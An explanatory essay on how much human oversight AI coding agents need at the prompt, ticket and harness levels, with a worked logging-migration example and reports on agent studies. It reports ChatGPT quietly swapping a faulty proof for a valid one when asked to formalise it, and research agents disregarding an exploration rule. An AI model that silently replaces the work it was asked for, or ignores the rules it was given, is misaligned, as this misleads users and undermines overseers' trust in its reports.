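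A Lean proof doesn't make the accompanying paper reliable either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors. Lean accepted it, so the theorem is true, but anyone who took this to confirm the written proof would have trusted a false argument.

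Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. One step in the paper limits the size of a function using four additional derivatives (measures of how quickly another function changes), while the closest statement in Lean needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound with a different argument. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

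They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. That result rules out a program that works for every text. Specialists can still compare one paper with its Lean code, but doing so takes time.

In this case the difference is unlikely to affect the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Once readers have checked the theorem's statement in Lean, they can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem holds, but they still have to check any step from the paper that they want to use in their own work.

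Formalising and verifying the proof took 17 hours, about a fifth as long as finding it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Making a proof understandable to people is separate work. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read one of the October manuscripts, which was on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

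OpenAI took a different approach later in October, when it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. They said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. This spares mathematicians from spending time on a proof that may fail, but until the committee releases it, nobody outside can look for mistakes that the five have missed.

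## Comparing the three levels on the same work

A hypothetical company has 200 services, separate programs for tasks such as payments, search and shipping. Each service logs what it does in plain sentences such as "Payment 4711 failed after 3 attempts". The company wants to move to structured logs, where the same entry has named fields for the event (payment failed), the payment number (4711) and the number of attempts (3). Engineers could then find every payment that failed after three attempts without guessing how each team worded its messages.

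The work is less mechanical than it looks because some services have alarms that search the log for an exact phrase, such as "failed after". If an agent replaces the sentence containing that phrase with fields, the alarm stops working. The service's tests still pass, so the company may not notice until payments fail and nobody gets a warning.

### One migration at each level

At the prompt level, a developer opens a session for the payments service, pastes in an example of the new format and asks the agent to convert the logs. When the agent proposes deleting the old sentence, the developer remembers the alarm and tells the agent to keep the sentence in a field called "message". The correction takes seconds, and missing the mistake would have affected only one service. But 199 services remain, and someone who knows about the payments alarm may not know about the one in shipping.

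At the ticket level, the developer writes one ticket and copies it for every service. It describes the format and includes a request for a list of the service's alarms and some sample entries from before and after the change. The developer then sees a board with 200 cards and, as agents finish, a pull request for each. If the ticket doesn't mention the old sentence, every agent that starts before someone corrects the ticket may delete that sentence. If ten agents work at once, each takes an hour per service, and the first review comes after three hours, the error could affect 30 finished services and ten more under way.

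At the harness level, the developer has an agent write a shared logging function that always keeps the old sentence, a lint rule that rejects any other way of writing to the log, and a test that creates a sample entry for each alarm and checks that the alarm goes off. The developer then needs only a one-line request per service and looks mainly at the services that fail these checks. If the shared function records times in the wrong time zone, all 200 logs will be wrong. The developer can fix the function once, although the entries already written stay wrong. If agents had instead changed the code separately in each service, following a faulty instruction, the mistake could need 200 repairs.

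| | Prompt level | Ticket level | Harness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person writes | Instructions and corrections for each service | One ticket, copied for each service | A shared function, a lint rule and an alarm test |
| What they see | The agent's steps | The board and the finished pull requests | The services that fail the checks, and a few that pass |
| When they can correct a mistake | During the run | Before a run starts or after it ends | Before the rollout, or later for all services together |
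| How far a mistake can spread | One service | Every service whose agent starts before the correction | All 200 services, and new ones later |
| Assumed attention | 15 minutes per service | 60 minutes, plus 5 per service | 480 minutes, plus 2 per service |
| Total for 200 services | 50 hours | About 18 hours | About 15 hours |

Under these assumptions, tickets take less attention than sessions with more than six services, and the harness takes less than tickets with more than 140. The second threshold is sensitive to the estimates, and would rise to 420 if reviewing a pull request took three minutes instead of five. The harness's checks would also apply to every log entry that agents write after the migration, which may be a better reason to build them than the time saved on the migration itself.

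Spotify makes changes of this kind across its whole code base, and its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes an earlier system in which engineers wrote small programs to rewrite the code of thousands of components. Such a program is still a good choice if all 200 services write to their logs in the same way, but an agent is more useful when each team logs differently.

Spotify writes one detailed prompt for its agents, keeps it under version control and reuses it across many repositories. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) recommends stating in the prompt when an agent should do nothing, because otherwise it may attempt a change that a repository's version of the programming language can't support. The agent also has a "verify" tool that runs the formatter, linter and tests. Although people write a prompt, this is closer to ticket-level and harness-level control because they write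 it once and don't follow each run.

In Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the person in charge sees how many pull requests the agents have created, how many have been merged and which ones need attention. The company's most recent Java migration across its backend services took three days. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports an overall pace of 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days. These figures show that one prompt can serve many repositories, but Spotify doesn't compare the results with the same migration done in sessions. In 2025 it admitted that it was working "mostly by intuition", without a structured way to tell which prompts worked best or whether a merged change had solved the original problem.

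### The lack of a direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared all three levels on the same work. The times in the table are assumptions, and the rows on correction and spread follow from how the tools work. Long and colleagues compared two ways of supervising sessions. OpenAI's figures for Symphony and for its project without hand-written code are company reports with no control group.

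The closest experiment to this comparison looks at where people put written rules. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with rules in several places, including the user's request, the project's instruction file and the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the agent). The models followed between 72% and 86% of the rules, but only 66% to 79% of those that went against what they would have done otherwise.

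A smaller test gave nine models conflicting rules in different places. The models generally followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's request over those in tool and skill descriptions. The main test can't show which place works best, because each rule appeared only where a real team might put it. An AI judge also helped decide 87% of the verdicts.

The experiment didn't measure human attention or include automatic checks that block a merge, so it can't rank the three levels. It does suggest how much a team can expect from instructions alone. If agents followed the instruction to keep the old sentence in only 80% of the 200 services, the other 40 would lose it, and the team would still need a check to find them.

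### When a correction should become a standing rule

A standing rule saves time if, over the same period:

occurrences × share prevented × minutes per correction > minutes to write and maintain the rule

Suppose that after the migration, reviewers find old-style log entries in new code 20 times a month and spend 6 minutes on each correction. A rule that prevents 80% of them saves 96 minutes a month. If the rule takes 90 minutes to write and 10 minutes a month to maintain, it saves a net 86 minutes a month and makes up for the writing time in about a month.

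With one occurrence a month, the rule saves 4.8 minutes a month but takes 10 to maintain, so it never saves time overall. With three a month, it takes more than 20 months to break even. For a single migration, a team can count occurrences over the whole job and delete the rule at the end. If 60 of the 200 services would need a 6-minute correction, preventing 80% of those corrections saves 288 minutes.

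The share of mistakes that rules prevent is usually the hardest part to estimate. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 preferences taken from cases where developers had corrected coding agents. Six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the preferences without any rules, 55.0% with the rules as text, and 70.1% when the rules also stated where they applied and software checked them during the run.

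The text therefore prevented about a third of the violations, and the checked rules a little over half. At those rates, the logging rule would save as much time as it took to write in about three months as text and in about a month and a half with checks, assuming both versions took equally long to write. A lint rule for log entries could prevent more violations, because a program can recognise nearly all of them. Many of the preferences in the test concerned style or ways of working, which are harder to check.

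Some teams report higher success. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform with more than 35 services. When a review comment points out a mistake that seems likely to recur, engineers turn the comment into a rule, such as one requiring structured log messages. After the team added rules against nine kinds of mistake, none of the nine recurred in 74 "exposures".

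That evidence is weaker than it sounds. An exposure is one later session counted for one rule, so a single session can count nine times, and the study recorded only 11 sessions. The logging rule had nine exposures, and nine sessions without the mistake are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with the mistake recurring in up to 28% of sessions. Some sessions may also have given the agent no chance to break the rule, since the work included investigating incidents and reviewing code. The study had no control group, and Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty present the result as an observation from one deployment.

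Written rules can also make an agent's other work worse. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which instruction files tended to lower agents' success on Python tasks and raised computing costs by more than 20%. A team evaluating a rule should therefore consider its effect on other work.

### How far a wrong rule spreads

A wrong rule can spoil every run it applies to until someone notices, whereas a wrong prompt spoils only one. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added such a rule to Claude Code's system prompt to make the agent less wordy. The rule limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The company then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines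 from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the rule on 20 April.

A user who watched every step of a session could hardly have traced a bad result to that line, because agents also fail for other reasons and a small loss of quality shows up only over many runs. Two other changes to Claude Code had already caused complaints that spring. One was a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning, and it had passed human reviews, automated reviews and tests. Because the changes affected different groups of users at different times, the complaints at first looked like normal variation.

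The team that Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe discovered during a code review that two of its rules conflicted. One required code to close certain resources after using them. A later rule prohibited code from closing one kind of network connection, because the framework managed it. The team then narrowed the first rule.

Automatic changes to a harness can often cause new failures while fixing old ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, coding agents revise their own code after failing a task. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed its logs and found that a typical change repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The changes were also no better at repairing the failure that prompted them than at repairing other failures.

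The system still improved when it tested its changes and built mostly on the best versions, and the best agent in that run scored 50%. In another run, every working change replaced the previous version, whatever its score. That run started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 attempts. An older model, o1, proposed the changes, so current models may do better. But the difference between the runs is a good reason to test a change to the harness before keeping it.

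For the logging migration, the developer could first apply the rules to ten services. If the rules break alarms in 20% of services, ten chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one affected service. At 5%, the chance is 40%. The developer can improve on this by choosing services that differ, such as the oldest one, the one with the most alarms and one in another programming language. After ten successful conversions, they could move on to 50 before starting the rest. Anthropic now plans a similar gradual release for any prompt change that could reduce quality, along with a waiting period and tests on each model.

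The team can also test a check before it takes effect. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a model writes examples that follow a rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without access to the intended answers. The check takes effect only if its results and the labels both match the intended answers on every example.

A trial often saves more time than it takes. Suppose one new rule in 20 is faulty, and a faulty rule spoils all 200 services, each of which takes 15 minutes to repair. The expected repair time is 150 minutes per new rule, more than the 90 minutes it took to write. Checking a trial on ten services, at five minutes each, takes 50 minutes. If the trial exposes nine out of ten faulty rules, the expected repair time falls to about 22 minutes, including repairs to the trial services, so the trial saves more than an hour per rule on average.

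Version history helps when a faulty rule gets past the trial. If the team added the rule after converting 80 services and discovers the fault after 160, the history shows that only the last 80 need rechecking. Restoring the earlier version keeps the fault out of the remaining 40, but the team still has to find and correct the errors in services that agents have already converted.

### Which conditions favour each level

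The choice of level depends first on how clearly someone can describe the right result. At the start of the migration, the company may not know which fields its engineers need. A developer can find out by converting one or two services in sessions and trying to search the new logs. If the company wrote 200 tickets before this test, they would all contain the same guess about which fields to include.

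Once the aim is clear, the amount of preparation worth doing depends on how often the work recurs. A single unusual service may justify only a session, and a few similar ones may justify a ticket. The harness becomes worthwhile when the same decision comes up often enough to satisfy the break-even rule.

People can stop reading every result only if something else can check it. A program can test whether each entry has the required fields and whether the alarms still go off. It can't reliably tell whether an engineer will find the entries useful, or whether a comment field contains a customer's medical details. If the company can't check these automatically, it has to request suitable evidence in its tickets, and a person has to review at least a sample of the results.

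The harder an action is to undo, the earlier it has to be checked. The team can usually review changes to logging code after the run. But the harness should stop an agent from deleting the old logs until a person approves the deletion, even if the agent has handled 199 other services without a fault.

One job can therefore need all three levels. Converting ordinary log entries comes up often and is easy to check, so the harness can handle most of it. Deciding which customer details may appear in a log needs judgement, but the company can turn each decision into a rule for later services.

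### Testing the conditions on research

AI research differs from the logging migration on two of these conditions, because its aim is less clear and no program can reliably judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two papers that were not yet public to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data have changed too much for a certain kind of model to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

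The agents did all the engineering without human help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and one said an agent had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

The setup resembled a ticket with a large harness. The agents had a research question, written rules, budget monitors and several AI reviewers. People mostly stayed out of the work, but they fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

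The written rules did little to improve the agents' judgement. In earlier trials, agents had settled on an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach.

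A better harness could have prevented some of the failures. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit, which a program could have enforced. A program could also have enforced the 48 hours, but it couldn't have made the agents use the time well. Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness after the early trials. The model made broad changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

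These results fit the expectation that tasks with unclear aims need a person's judgement during the work. A researcher who checked the work after five hours could have told the agent to test its other ideas before abandoning them. But no group in the study worked that way, so nobody knows whether it would have produced a better paper. The models may also have been too weak for the task at any level of control.

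The study also covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex led to similar problems. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar setup built and released an iPhone app without help. The experiments suggest that the kind of task matters more than its length, although they used different models.

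### How a problem moves between levels

The alarm problem shows how teams can combine the levels. The developer first notices it in a session, when the agent is about to delete a sentence that an alarm depends on. They then know only that one service has such an alarm. They add a question about alarms to the tickets for the next ten services, and the answers show that four have such alarms and that two of the alarms also depend on word order. The team can now state the requirement precisely, so it adds the alarm test to the harness.

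Writing the test after the first session would have been quicker, but it might have checked only for the phrase "failed after". The team learned from the ten tickets what the test had to cover. When it runs on all 200 services, perhaps 180 pass and 20 fail. Those 20 become tickets, and the few that agents can't resolve go back to sessions. For example, one service's log may also be a legal record, and someone has to decide whether its wording can change.

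Companies that describe their methods in detail combine levels in similar ways. Symphony, for example, combines tickets with a shared instruction file. Lopopolo reports that his team enforces structured logging with a lint rule and turns written guidance into code when the guidance isn't enough. Spotify recommends adding tests and linters to the repositories themselves, because they help every later prompt and every other agent.

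The work still depends on how uniform the code is. In a Spotify project to move about 1,800 data pipelines to new datasets, the least standardised of three frameworks was harder for the agent, according to a summary on daily.dev. People had to write long background files for the agent before it started. Spotify's original post, the fourth in its *Background Coding Agents* series, says the company planned to let the agent gather this information itself from tickets and documentation. That would reduce the writing, but the agent could also pick up outdated decisions from old tickets.

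Böckeler argues that a good harness should not necessarily eliminate people's input, but should direct it to where it matters most. In the migration, the developer would spend little time on the 180 services that pass and more on the legal record, where no existing rule gives the answer.
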